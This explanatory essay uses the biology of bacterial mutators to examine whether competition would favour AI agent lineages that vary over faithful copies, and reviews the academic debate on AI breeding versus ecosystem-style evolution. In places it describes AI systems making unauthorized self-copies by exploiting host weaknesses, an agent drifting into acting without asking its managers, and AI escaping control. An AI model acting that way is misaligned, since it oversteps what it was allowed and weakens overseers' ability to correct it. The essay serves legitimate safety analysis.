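# Would competition favor AI agents that vary over AI agents that copy themselves faithfully?

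## How bacteria with high mutation rates can win

A mutator is an organism whose mutation rate is far above normal across its whole genome, usually because one of its DNA repair genes no longer works. Mutators often take over laboratory populations of bacteria, even though most mutations do nothing or do harm, and biologists have been working out why since about 1970. Their explanation may also apply to AI agents that copy themselves, because these would form lineages too, each consisting of an agent and all its descendants. If mutators can beat more careful copiers, then AI lineages that change a lot from copy to copy, including in their goals, might beat lineages that preserve themselves. Whether this follows depends on what lets mutators win.

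### Mutation, fitness and descent

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, reproduces by copying its genome of about five million DNA letters and dividing in two. A mutation is a change in those letters that descendants inherit. *Changing Mutation Rates*, a summary by the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) of results from its twelve laboratory populations of *E. coli*, reports that the ancestral strain miscopies about one letter in ten billion per generation. So only about one new cell in 2,000 carries a new single-letter mutation. A mutation is no more likely to arise when it would be useful.

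Fitness is the average number of copies a type leaves in the next generation. Some mutations raise fitness, but many more lower it, because there are more ways to break a working cell than to improve it.

These bacteria reproduce asexually. Each cell inherits the entire genome of its one parent, so two mutations in the same line of descent stay together. Geneticists use the term "linkage" for this tendency of two traits to be inherited together. Recombination breaks linkage by mixing inherited material from different lineages, as sex does, so without recombination linkage is permanent.

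A mutator gene is one example of a modifier, which is any inherited trait that sets how much offspring differ from their parent. Unlike a gene for faster growth, which helps every cell that carries it, a mutator gene may not affect growth. Whether it spreads or disappears then depends on the other mutations that arise in the same genome. Biologists call this indirect selection.

### How a broken repair gene spreads

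A bacterium's mutation rate typically rises about a hundredfold if a mutation disables *mutS*, a gene for a protein that corrects mismatched DNA bases, or *mutT*, a gene for an enzyme that destroys a damaged building block of DNA. Even so, about 95% of its daughter cells carry no new mutation, and its descendants keep multiplying at nearly the normal rate.

At some point one descendant gains a useful mutation, such as one that lets it take up scarce sugar faster. Its offspring inherit this mutation together with the broken repair gene. They outgrow the other cells, and after enough generations the whole population descends from that one cell. Every member now has the broken gene, even though it never made any cell grow faster. This is called hitchhiking, where a trait spreads because it is inherited together with a different, useful change.

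By the early 1980s mutator strains had already beaten normal ones in several long competitions, but it was still unclear whether they won by producing more beneficial mutations or because the mutator gene itself made cells grow faster. Chao and Cox (1983) tested these explanations in *Competition Between High and Low Mutating Strains of Escherichia coli*. They grew the bacteria in chemostats, vessels in which fresh medium drips in at a constant rate and the same volume flows out, so that the population stays the same size and a faster-growing type gradually displaces a slower one. Each of their eleven chemostats held about 12 billion cells, with glucose in short supply and a generation lasting about 2.4 hours. Each began with a mixture of a *mutT* mutator and a normal strain that differed from it only in *mutT* and in the markers used for counting. The starting mixtures ranged from roughly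 equal numbers to about one mutator per million normal cells.

The mutators won in seven vessels. For about 60 generations, the ratio of mutators to normal cells hardly changed. Then the logarithm of the ratio rose by about 0.16 per generation. The normal strain won in the other four vessels, all of which had started with fewer than about 7 mutators per 100,000 normal cells. It began to gain later, after about 85 generations, but at almost the same rate.

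The lag is evidence against the explanation that the mutator gene itself speeds up growth. That effect would have appeared from the first day, but the difference during the lag was too small to distinguish from zero and, if anything, favored the non-mutators. The matching rates of gain suggest that both strains found similar useful mutations, but that mutators found them more often.

The lags can be used to estimate how much more often improved cells occurred among the mutators. Chao and Cox estimated that improved cells outgrew their unimproved relatives at a rate of 0.21 per generation. Over 60 generations that is a factor of e^(0.21 × 60), or about 300,000, so for improved cells to overtake the rest of the mutator strain in that time, about one mutator in 300,000 must have been improved at the start. The same calculation for the normal strain, with its lag of 85 generations, gives about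 one in 50 million. Chao and Cox warn that these figures have large errors because they depend exponentially on the estimated rate and lag, but they agree fairly well with the starting ratio above which mutators were observed to win. A group of fewer than 300,000 mutators would probably contain no improved cell, so in a vessel of 12 billion cells the break-even ratio should be near 3 per 100,000. The observed ratio was 7 per 100,000.

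Raynes and Weinreich (2019), in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, used computer simulations to show that selection favors mutators even when they are rare. Biologists had long taken the cut-off in the chemostats to mean that selection favors mutators when they are common and works against them when they are rare. Raynes and Weinreich simulated populations of ten million cells, in which the mutators had a hundred times the normal mutation rate. They tried many starting frequencies and ran each case at least 100,000 times. In single runs, as in the chemostats, mutators lost if they started below a threshold and won if they started above it. When the results were averaged over all the runs, there was no threshold, and mutators ended above their starting frequency whatever it had been.

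Any one mutator's descendants had a 5.6 in 10,000 chance of taking over the population, compared with one in ten million for a gene with no effect. That chance did not depend on how many other mutators there were. With *n* mutators at the start, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00056)^*n*, which is about 0.6% for ten mutators, 43% for a thousand and over 99% for ten thousand. An experimenter who runs one vessel at each starting ratio will nearly always see rare mutators lose and common ones win, and will mistake a smooth rise in the odds for a threshold. This correction doesn't affect the mechanism that Chao and Cox identified, but it does mean that selection can favor even a single mutator.

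Mutators also appear without an experimenter adding them. In the LTEE, six of the twelve populations had become mutators by generation 50,000. Breaking any one of about a dozen large genes can produce a mutator, so new mutators keep arising while their harmful mutations keep removing them. This balance keeps mutators at somewhere between one cell in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At a frequency of 0.05%, mutators have roughly a 5% chance of producing the next useful mutation that sweeps the population. After fourteen sweeps, a mutator has more likely than not produced at least one of them.

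### What the extra mutations cost

Once mutators are a little more common, the arithmetic becomes lopsided. Take a population in which they make up 1% and mutate 100 times as often as the rest. Their share of all new mutations, and so of all new useful ones, is

(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) = 1 / 1.99,

or just over half. When they reach half the population, the odds that the next winner comes from among them are 100 to 1. A mutator that has been lucky once is therefore very hard to dislodge, as long as there are useful mutations left to find.

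But a high mutation rate also increases mutational load, the fitness a lineage loses to harmful mutations. *Consequences of mutator hitchhiking in asexual populations* (Sniegowski, 2017) puts the rate of harmful mutation in *E. coli* at 0.0002 per genome per generation, and at 0.02 for a mutator strain with 100 times the normal mutation rate. In the long run, harmful mutations reduce an asexual lineage's growth by about as much as the rate at which they occur, so the mutator's disadvantage would be close to 2%. The estimate from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) is about 1%.

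Whether a load of 1% undoes the advantage in the example depends on how long the next useful mutation takes to appear. Over 60 generations, the load shrinks the mutators from 1% of the population to about 0.55%, and their chance of producing that mutation falls from a half to a little over a third. Over 500 generations with no useful mutation, they would dwindle to fewer than one cell in 10,000, and their chance would fall below 1%. But Chao and Cox note that improved bacterial mutants often grow 10% to 20% faster than their parents. One such mutation outweighs the load many times over, provided that it comes soon.

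A mutator is better off than a constant 1% handicap suggests, because its load of harmful mutations builds up gradually. A new mutator starts with the same genome as its neighbors, apart from the broken gene. Mildly harmful mutations then accumulate over many generations, and natural selection cannot act against them before they occur, as Sniegowski points out in his lecture. The hitchhiking may therefore be over before the full load has built up. For the same reason, a second mutator gene can hitchhike on top of the first, and in simulations the mutation rate sometimes climbs until the population dies out. Very high rates are dangerous in small populations. Sniegowski's group took lines of *E. coli* that mutated at about 4,500 times the normal rate and repeatedly reduced them to single cells over some 1,250 generations, and eleven lines went extinct.

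Yeast offers a test of how much the timing matters, since yeast cells can live with either one copy of each gene (haploid) or two (diploid). A harmful mutation in a diploid cell often has little effect, because the second copy still works. In a haploid cell nothing hides it. Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, started asexual populations with about half normal cells and half mutators that lacked a repair gene and mutated some 60 times as often. The mutators rose in all ten diploid populations and came close to taking over seven of them within 150 generations. In all ten haploid populations they declined toward extinction. (They also declined in populations that reproduced sexually.)

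The haploid mutators were already 2.4% less fit than normal cells before the competition began, while the diploid ones showed no measurable handicap. Raynes and colleagues think the most likely reason is that mutators keep producing lethal or badly damaging mutations, which take effect immediately in haploid cells. They could not rule out that losing the gene harms haploid cells directly. If their preferred explanation is right, the same mutator wins in diploid cells but loses in haploid ones because diploid cells hide the effects of most of its harmful mutations.

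A high mutation rate can help a lineage win a competition without benefiting the population as a whole. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) let strains with four different mutation rates, the highest about 100 times the lowest, evolve for 3,000 generations, and found that high rates held adaptation back. A mutator gene can spread anyway because its spread depends on what happens to its own lineage in the next few sweeps, not on the state of the whole population thousands of generations later.

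### Too few rivals, or too many

Mutators that are favored in a large population can be disfavored in a small one. This doesn't happen to an ordinary useful gene. In a small population, chance swamps the gene's effect but never makes it harmful. *Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size* (Raynes, Wylie and colleagues, 2018) gives an approximate rule for populations small enough that useful mutations arise one at a time.

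Suppose harmful mutations are 100 times as common as useful ones. The first mutation that affects fitness in a mutator's lineage then has about one chance in 100 of being useful. A new mutation that raises fitness by 10% has only about an 18% chance of spreading through the population, because most such mutations die out by bad luck. The mutator therefore has about 1.8 chances in 1,000 of taking over by hitchhiking on a useful mutation, whatever the size of the population. A gene with no effect takes over by luck with a chance of one divided by the population size, so the mutator does better than such a gene in populations of more than about 550. In smaller populations it does worse, because its load of harmful mutations keeps it from taking over by luck and useful mutations come too seldom to make up the difference.

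Raynes and colleagues then tested the rule on yeast. The mutator had a mutation rate about 20 times normal and made up about half of each population at the start. The researchers controlled population size by setting how many cells they moved to fresh medium at each transfer.

| Cells carried over at each transfer | Competitions | Mutators won | Mutators lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 276 | 162 | 25 |
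| About 80 | 275 | 112 | 124 |
| About 20 | 273 | 53 | 208 |

The remaining competitions were undecided after 225 to 250 generations. All the mutator winners measured from the large populations were fitter than their ancestors, as hitchhiking requires. Most normal winners from the small populations were no fitter than their ancestors, and won because harmful mutations had made the mutators less fit.

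Mutators can also lose their advantage when populations are very large. *Contrasting dynamics of a mutator allele in asexual populations of differing size* (2012) followed asexual yeast populations of several sizes. Mutators took over the smaller populations quickly and larger ones more slowly. In the very large populations, normal cells displaced the mutators, even though the mutators still produced useful mutations at a higher rate.

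The first part of this pattern is expected from clonal interference. In a big population, several useful mutations arise in different lineages at about the same time. Without recombination they cannot combine in one cell, so the lineages compete. The paper's conjectured explanation for the reversal is that clonal interference combines with the mutator gene's harm to fitness and with rare mutations of unusually large benefit. In a population so large that normal cells also acquire these rare mutations, mutators gain less from acquiring small improvements sooner, and the gene still reduces their fitness. Population size alone cannot explain the reversal, because Chao and Cox's mutators won in vessels of 12 billion cells, but their gene did not detectably reduce fitness at the start.

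### When there is little left to improve

All of this depends on the population having room to improve. As that room shrinks, the same arithmetic starts to favor lower mutation rates. In one of the LTEE populations that mutators had taken over, two lineages separately evolved about half the mutators' rate and displaced the full mutators. Halving the rate was probably better than returning to normal in one step, because it cut the load from about 1% to 0.5% while leaving the cells with 50 times the normal supply of useful mutations. Mutation rates can also shift in much shorter experiments. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (Wei, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports rapid changes in *E. coli* populations kept for 1,000 days under different feeding intervals and transfer volumes.

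This is an instance of the reduction principle, which holds that selection favors lower rates of variation near equilibrium. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* states the principle for large, randomly mating populations in a constant environment, where the only rates of mutation, recombination and migration that no rival variant can displace are the lowest possible ones, typically zero. When a population is already as well adapted as it can be, every change is for the worse, so a gene variant that causes fewer changes leaves more surviving descendants. This may be part of the reason that mutators are rarer in the wild than laboratory results would suggest. Two surveys that Chao and Cox cite found four mutators among 110 natural isolates and one among 408.

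So selection sometimes raises the rate of variation and sometimes lowers it. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, propose a simple model that covers both cases. They describe an organism by a single trait, *z*, and place the best possible value at zero. Fitness falls with the square of the distance from zero. A parent whose trait is *z*₀ has offspring whose traits scatter around *z*₀ with variance *σ*², and a modifier gene sets the size of *σ*. The change in fitness for an offspring with trait *z* is then

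Δ*r* = *z*₀² − *z*².

If a parent is at −2, an offspring that lands 0.4 closer to the optimum, at −1.6, gains 1.44, and one that lands 0.4 farther away, at −2.4, loses 1.76. The average is a loss of 0.16, which is 0.4 squared. In general, variation causes an average loss of *σ*², however far the parent is from the optimum, and this loss grows faster and faster as *σ* increases.

However, a lineage that hits on a big improvement can take over, so selection does not depend on averages alone. Among the offspring that improve on their parent, the average gain rises with *σ* and then levels off at a value that depends on how far the parent was from the optimum. Since the harm from variation accelerates while the benefit levels off, this suggests that an intermediate amount of variation is best. For a parent already at the optimum, variation has no benefit and the best amount is zero, in line with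 the reduction principle.

Weinreich and colleagues argue that three things move the best amount:

- The pace of environmental change. A population chasing a moving optimum stays at a distance from it, so more variation pays. This may fail when conditions merely cycle back and forth.
- How long the modifier stays together with the changes it produces. In asexual organisms they never part. If offspring did not resemble their parents at all, high-variation genes would almost never succeed, since the lucky results would be gone after one generation. Beyond about the time that a useful mutation needs to take over, a longer association probably adds little.
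- Population size, for the reason the small yeast populations illustrate. Away from the optimum, selection goes against variation in populations of moderate size and comes to favor it in larger ones.

This self-described toy model predicts that an optimum exists, but not yet where it lies. The argument for an intermediate optimum holds only if the harm from variation accelerates as variation increases and the benefit levels off. Some forms of selection also change the balance. For example, truncation selection, where everything above a cut-off survives and everything below it is discarded, reduces the penalty for high variation. Still, the model shows that neither variability nor faithful copying is always an advantage.

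For a mutator to win in a reasonably large population, then, the following should hold:

- Descent is asexual, so that offspring inherit one parent's genome whole.
- Linkage lasts at least as long as a useful mutation takes to spread.
- Variation is blind, so that the only way to get more useful changes is to make more changes of every kind.
- Useful mutations remain to be found, and the next one comes soon enough.
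- The load falls due late, after the hitchhiking is done.

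## The argument from mutators to AI agents

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model. Anyone who has an agent's files can run another copy of it. A lineage of agents is faithful if copies keep the parent's goals and design unless someone deliberately adopts a change, and variable if copies routinely differ from the parent, including in their goals.

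### The argument in steps

The argument below, that competition should favor variable lineages, is a reconstruction that combines the biology of mutators with a separate debate about whether natural selection will shape AI systems.

1. AI lineages compete, and the more successful ones leave more copies.
2. An inherited trait sets how much an agent's copies differ from it.
3. Lineages adapt mainly through selection among variants.
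4. The variation is blind, so a change is no likelier to arise when it would be useful.
5. An improvement stays with the lineage that found it.
6. Whatever varies an agent's capabilities also varies its goals.
7. New variants keep paying.

Conclusion: competition wears away fidelity to goals.

Suppose one company sells coding agents that freely rewrite their own instructions whenever they make a copy, and a rival sells agents that copy themselves exactly. Most of the rewrites have no effect or do harm. But if the changes are blind, the next big improvement will probably appear among the agents that rewrite themselves, because they try more changes. The agent with the improvement wins customers and leaves more copies, which inherit both the improvement and the habit of rewriting. As long as the rival can't take over the improvement, the habit spreads with it, just as a broken repair gene spreads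 by hitchhiking.

Premise 7 requires that some improvements are left to find. Once few remain, agents that copy themselves exactly win, just as bacteria with low mutation rates win once they are well adapted. AI agents may reach that point early in some settings. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most loops in which a model improves itself without help soon level off.

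Premise 6 introduces goals into the argument. The new goals need not help an agent compete. If they don't affect how many copies it leaves, selection neither removes nor favors them, and they accumulate at the rate they arise. Suppose each copying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing a lineage's goals. After 1,000 copyings in a row, the chance that the goals have never changed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the rate is 100 times higher, that chance falls below half after seven copyings. Whether competition also rewards particular goals is a separate question.

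An agent with goals has a reason to protect them, because a copy with different goals will work toward something else. The argument is compatible with this, but if its premises are true, the lineages that protect their goals most strictly end up outnumbered.

### What mutation means for software

In *E. coli* a mutation is a copying mistake, and software can avoid nearly all of those. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, cites an error rate of about one letter in 100,000 for the raw copying of DNA. Proofreading and repair then correct most of the errors, which brings *E. coli*'s rate down to one in ten billion. A large model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might fill a file of 16 trillion bits, so at *E. coli*'s rate each copy would contain about 1,600 errors. A computer can catch such errors by comparing a short fingerprint of the original file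 with one of the copy, and it can repeat the copying if the two differ.

People therefore choose to keep copying error in AI close to zero, and they can also choose to raise it. Biologists do this in Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs compete for processor time. The experimenter controls the mutation rate (*Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*), and each mutation replaces one instruction with another picked at random (*The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*). In bacteria, by contrast, the rate changes only by accident.

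Most changes to AI agents are deliberate updates. Developers retrain a model, train it further on a narrower set of examples, merge it with another model or rewrite the code around it. Some agents now do part of this work themselves. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what can persist from one version to the next: prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of added weights), tools, code and policies. A capability update is meant to change what an agent can do. A goal update changes what it tries to bring about, whether or not anyone intended that, so a single round of retraining can be both. Updates can also be much larger than mutations. Boudry and Friederich note that engineers may replace a whole design at once, whereas most mutations make small changes to a working design.

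An agent can also change while its weights and code stay the same. Many agents keep notes on earlier work, and a language model's behavior depends on its context, the text it has in front of it at the time. Imagine an agent whose job is to cut a company's costs. After a bad week it records that the managers dislike questions, and for months afterward it acts without asking. Nobody proposed this change or tested it. Such a change is drift through memory and context. (Biologists use "drift" for something else, chance changes in how common a gene is.)

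Drift matters to the argument only if new copies receive the agent's memory and so inherit its drift. If every copy starts from the original files with an empty memory, drift ends with the agent in which it happened. In some systems, drift is hard to separate from updating. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, and can combine this with updates to the underlying model.

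So premise 2 is plausible for AI, but the trait that sets the amount of variation is a mixture of how often developers or the agent itself make changes, how strictly they test them and how much memory a new copy receives. Unlike a repair gene, some of this may be company policy rather than part of the agent. A company can also keep an improvement and then make its copying more faithful right away, whereas the bacteria in the LTEE had to wait for further mutations before their mutation rate fell by half.

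The kind of change also affects how plausible premise 4 is. Drift may fit it best, because an agent writes its notes to finish the current job, and any effect on the goals of later copies is a side effect. Copying errors are also blind, but they are very rare. Updates are frequent, but people usually make them because they expect them to help.

### Natural selection or domestication

The novelist Samuel Butler speculated in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines might evolve and displace people. The current debate goes back to the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

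Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Natural selection acts on any population that meets all three, whether it consists of cells or programs. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet them because there will be many systems with different designs, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some will spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between states to then push people to hand decisions to whichever agents work best. He also expects these agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

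This claim is mainly about which traits will win, whereas the mutator argument is about how much lineages vary. Hendrycks comes close to the mutator conclusion when he imagines a future in which the systems least constrained by their programmers improve fastest and drift furthest from what the programmers intended.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but think this settles very little. The conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them as well as evolution in the wild does. They therefore turn to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, variation is plentiful and mostly small, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes in design make small changes in fitness, and success depends more on an individual's own features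 than on luck. Other cases lack one or more of these features. For example, most computer viruses spread at different rates but do not vary.

Boudry and Friederich think AI development falls well short of the clearest cases. Developers borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix, and designs change in leaps. Above all, people with some foresight guide both the variation and the selection. Boudry and Friederich consider the guided selection more important, and they compare it to domestication. A species is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, rather than because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself.

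Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since armies may breed AI systems for lethality. But they do not think market competition must breed dangerous traits. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its workings are so hard to understand.

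*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them and argues that selecting AI systems for usefulness tends to make them submissive and sycophantic, not domineering. But people's preferences shape a population only if they affect which agents leave copies. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models agents for which serving humans reduces replication. Selection can still favor the agents that serve if humans direct rewards to them. If every lineage shares the benefits equally, the benefits don't offset the reduction, and selection goes against serving.

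Domestication is a good reply to the claim that selection must make AI selfish, but a weaker reply to the mutator argument, because hitchhiking works no matter who does the selecting. Suppose a company tests a thousand variants of a coding agent and keeps the best ten. Humans fully control which agents leave copies, but the winners may still come mostly from the lineage that varies most. Their copies will inherit its tendency to vary, because the tests measured only coding. Keeping the top ten is also truncation selection, so a disastrous variant does the company no more harm than one that just misses the cut.

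So premise 1 can be true even if humans never lose control of how AI systems reproduce. Human breeders, unlike a chemostat, can look for agents whose goals have changed and discard them. This protects fidelity only as far as the breeders' tests can detect such changes.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, humans decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

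Breeder scenarios already exist. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, mentions AutoML-Zero, in which researchers evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations until core ideas of machine learning reappeared in some of them. Ecosystem scenarios also exist, but on a small scale. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time, and mutations come from faulty copying. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs that copied faster spread first. Parasites that relied on other programs to reproduce came next, followed by parasites of the parasites, though Ray had not asked for any of these outcomes.

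The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of the hard cases in between. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, tests that version, and adds it to the archive if it works. Because the agents are improving the skill they use to rewrite themselves, the three researchers see this as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is breeding, because humans chose the programming tasks used as tests, and those tests largely determine which agents have descendants. Boudry is right that humans set the standard, but this does not count against premise 1, since some lineages still leave more descendants than others.

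The two sides also disagree about whether breeding will keep AI under control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues against relying on it. Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which also makes it better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry answers that chess programs have long been far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can run code and use the internet.

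Another dispute concerns models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The three researchers think that many separate users, copying and selecting for their own purposes, resemble an ecology more than a farm. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of people who bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and adds that their varied tastes make one dangerous type less likely to take over everywhere. The mutator argument works in either case, but with many breeders, nobody has the job of checking a lineage's goals as it passes from user to user.

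Boudry condensed these objections into a comment, which PNAS published. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior alone, and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million runs, 100,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of showing no such failure. They also pointed out that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have exploited weaknesses in their host computers to make unauthorized copies.

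Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that breeders will probably see only outward behavior and that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders knew nothing of genes either. He rejects the suggestion that AI systems already deceive people for ends of their own, because whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies. He also objects to the appeal to the precautionary principle, since blocking a technology has downsides too.

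Both sides have made concessions. Müller and colleagues grant that the self-copying seen so far is not a result of evolution, and that evolving AI may be only beginning. According to The Brighter Side of News, they also accepted in the original paper that breeding is less likely than an ecosystem to end in catastrophe, and that open-ended self-improvement still happens mostly in sandboxes, closed test environments under human oversight. Boudry and Friederich agreed from the start that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be gravely dangerous. Boudry now finds it plausible that some will eventually escape, through accident or malice. He accepts the three researchers' comparison with antibiotic resistance, that any imperfect attempt to wipe out such systems favors those best at evading it. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software,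 with no final victory for the machines. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how close we are to an ecosystem, where agents multiply by winning resources for themselves, and how bad it would be. Premise 1 therefore holds today in its breeder form, where people choose which agents to copy. Nobody in the exchange shows that it holds in its ecosystem form.

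Rana and Singh, who wrote to PNAS about the same paper, think the distinction will be hard to use until regulators can measure it. They propose checking each deployment for five things:

- whether the system can start new instances of itself
- whether changes persist from one instance to the next
- whether it has some means of varying, such as rewriting or merging
- whether anything selects among the variants, be it a benchmark, a market or survival
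- whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers

A system with all five items on the list could become a lineage without a breeder. The list does not separate blind changes from planned ones, but that difference is crucial to the mutator argument.

The two sides largely agree on that point, and their view counts against premises 3 and 4. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that evolving AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for random mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin expected the same and thought it would make artificial organisms evolve far faster than living ones. Boudry and Friederich also expect engineers, and later perhaps AI systems themselves, to predict what a change will do before they make it.

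But if AI systems become too opaque for anyone to predict the effects of a change, developers may have to rely more on trial and error, which would bring back something like blind variation. Plant breeders already work this way. They cannot tell in advance which mutation they need, so they expose crops to radiation to raise the rate of random mutation and keep the few plants that turn out better.

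## Blind mutation and redesign with foresight

Premise 4 of the mutator argument is that changes to AI lineages are blind. If developers or agents can predict which changes will help, or catch the bad ones before later copies inherit them, a lineage can improve quickly and still copy itself faithfully.

### What makes a change blind

A blind change is no more likely to arise when it would be useful, but some blind changes can be much more common than others. Bacteria with a broken *mutT* gene, like the mutators in Chao and Cox's chemostats, make almost only one kind of error, in which an A–T pair of DNA letters becomes a C–G pair. The error is still blind, because the cell makes it equally often whether or not it helps.

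In 1943 the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether mutation is blind by exposing many separate cultures of *E. coli* to a virus. Many cultures had few or no resistant cells, and a handful had a great many. If contact with the virus had made cells resistant, the numbers should have been similar across cultures. Chance mutations while the cultures were still growing would produce this uneven result, because a mutant that appears early leaves many descendants before the virus arrives.

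Variation is directed when changes are proposed because they are predicted to help, even if the predictions are often wrong. Suppose 1% of the possible changes to an agent would improve it. A source that predicts well enough for 10% of its proposals to help is strongly directed, even though the other 90% fail. A blind source might also beat 1% if its bias happens to suit the conditions, so a better test is whether the proposals change when what is needed changes. A language model asked for faster code and then for shorter code will propose different edits, whereas a *mutT* cell makes the same kinds of errors in every environment.

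Whether a change is blind also depends on the purpose being considered. When an engineer rewrites an agent to run faster, the change is directed with respect to speed. But if nobody considered how the rewrite would affect the agent's honesty, any effect on honesty is blind.

### From random changes to planned redesign

The main ways of changing an AI system differ in what guides them:

| Source of change | What guides it | What it misses |
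|---|---|---|
| Random changes to weights | Nothing | Everything |
| Edits by a language model | Patterns in existing code, often with a record of past failures | Whether the edit works in this program |
| Gradient training | The slope of the training error at the current weights | Effects of larger steps, and whatever the training error leaves out |
| Planned redesign | Theory and small experiments | Surprises at full scale |

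Random changes to weights are the closest match to mutation. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, proves that such changes cannot, on average, improve a fully trained model as long as the problem stays the same. But if the problem shifts unpredictably, a swarm of randomly altered models can beat any single model, because one of them often happens to be close to the new answer. In simulations of simple prediction problems, the altered swarm contained the best model after about 80% of the shifts. The benefit was largest when the models drifted about as fast as the problem did, which fits the idea that variation helps a population track a moving optimum. However, Kruijssen assumes that nothing in past data predicts the shifts, so foresight could not help in this setting.

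Edits by a language model are more directed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an earlier system, Evolution through Large Models, that used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". Because of that training, the models tend to propose the kinds of edit that programmers make. Some successful edits can still be blind. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, agents repeatedly edit a training program. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists small adjustments to constants and changes of random seed among the edits that worked. A random seed is the arbitrary number that starts a program's random choices, and nobody can predict which seed will do best.

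At each step, gradient training calculates which way to move every weight to reduce the error on the training examples. In a model with *n* weights, a random step of the same length typically changes the error only 1/√*n* as much, or about 1/32,000 for a billion weights, and half the time it increases the error. So each gradient step is strongly directed, although training usually starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order.

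Planned redesign relies on the most foresight. Engineers replace part of a system because a theory or a smaller experiment gives them reason to expect an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an extreme case, the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for nearly all practical changes.

Premise 4 is therefore false for most deliberate updates. But directed changes often fail, and if released copies inherited every failure, a lineage with mediocre foresight might do little better than a mutator.

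### Testing changes on trial copies

A bacterium can test a mutation only in a living descendant, which suffers any harm the mutation does. The mutation rate therefore sets both how much the lineage explores and how much its offspring differ from their parents.

An AI lineage can set how many changes it tries separately from how faithfully it copies itself. A developer, or the agent itself, can make trial copies, change each one, test them and delete the failures. The released copies, which do the work and produce later generations, can all be exact duplicates of the trial copy that did best. Such a lineage may try thousands of changes a day and still copy itself faithfully.

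A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent could undergo 100 possible changes. One raises its fitness by 10%, 30 lower it by 10% and 69 do nothing. An unchanged copy has a fitness of 1. If every copy receives one random, untested change, the average fitness is

1 + (0.01 × 0.10) − (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.971.

Now suppose the developer makes 100 random picks from the same list, tests each on a trial copy, and releases exact copies of the improved version if there is one. The chance of finding the useful change at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The expected fitness is about 1.063, before subtracting the resources used for testing. The changes are still blind, but the developer doesn't release the ones that fail.

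Mutators win through rare successes, so the average does not determine who wins. Among 10,000 copies with one untested change each, about 100 would have the improvement. But those 100 would keep miscopying themselves, and 30% of their offspring would carry a new harmful change. If no further improvements turn up, miscopying multiplies their growth by 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9^*t* in generation *t*. By the fourth generation this outweighs the 10% gain, and the descendants of the improved copies grow more slowly than agents that never changed. A lineage that altered one copy in 20 would lose far less, as bacterial mutators do, but it would also try fewer changes.

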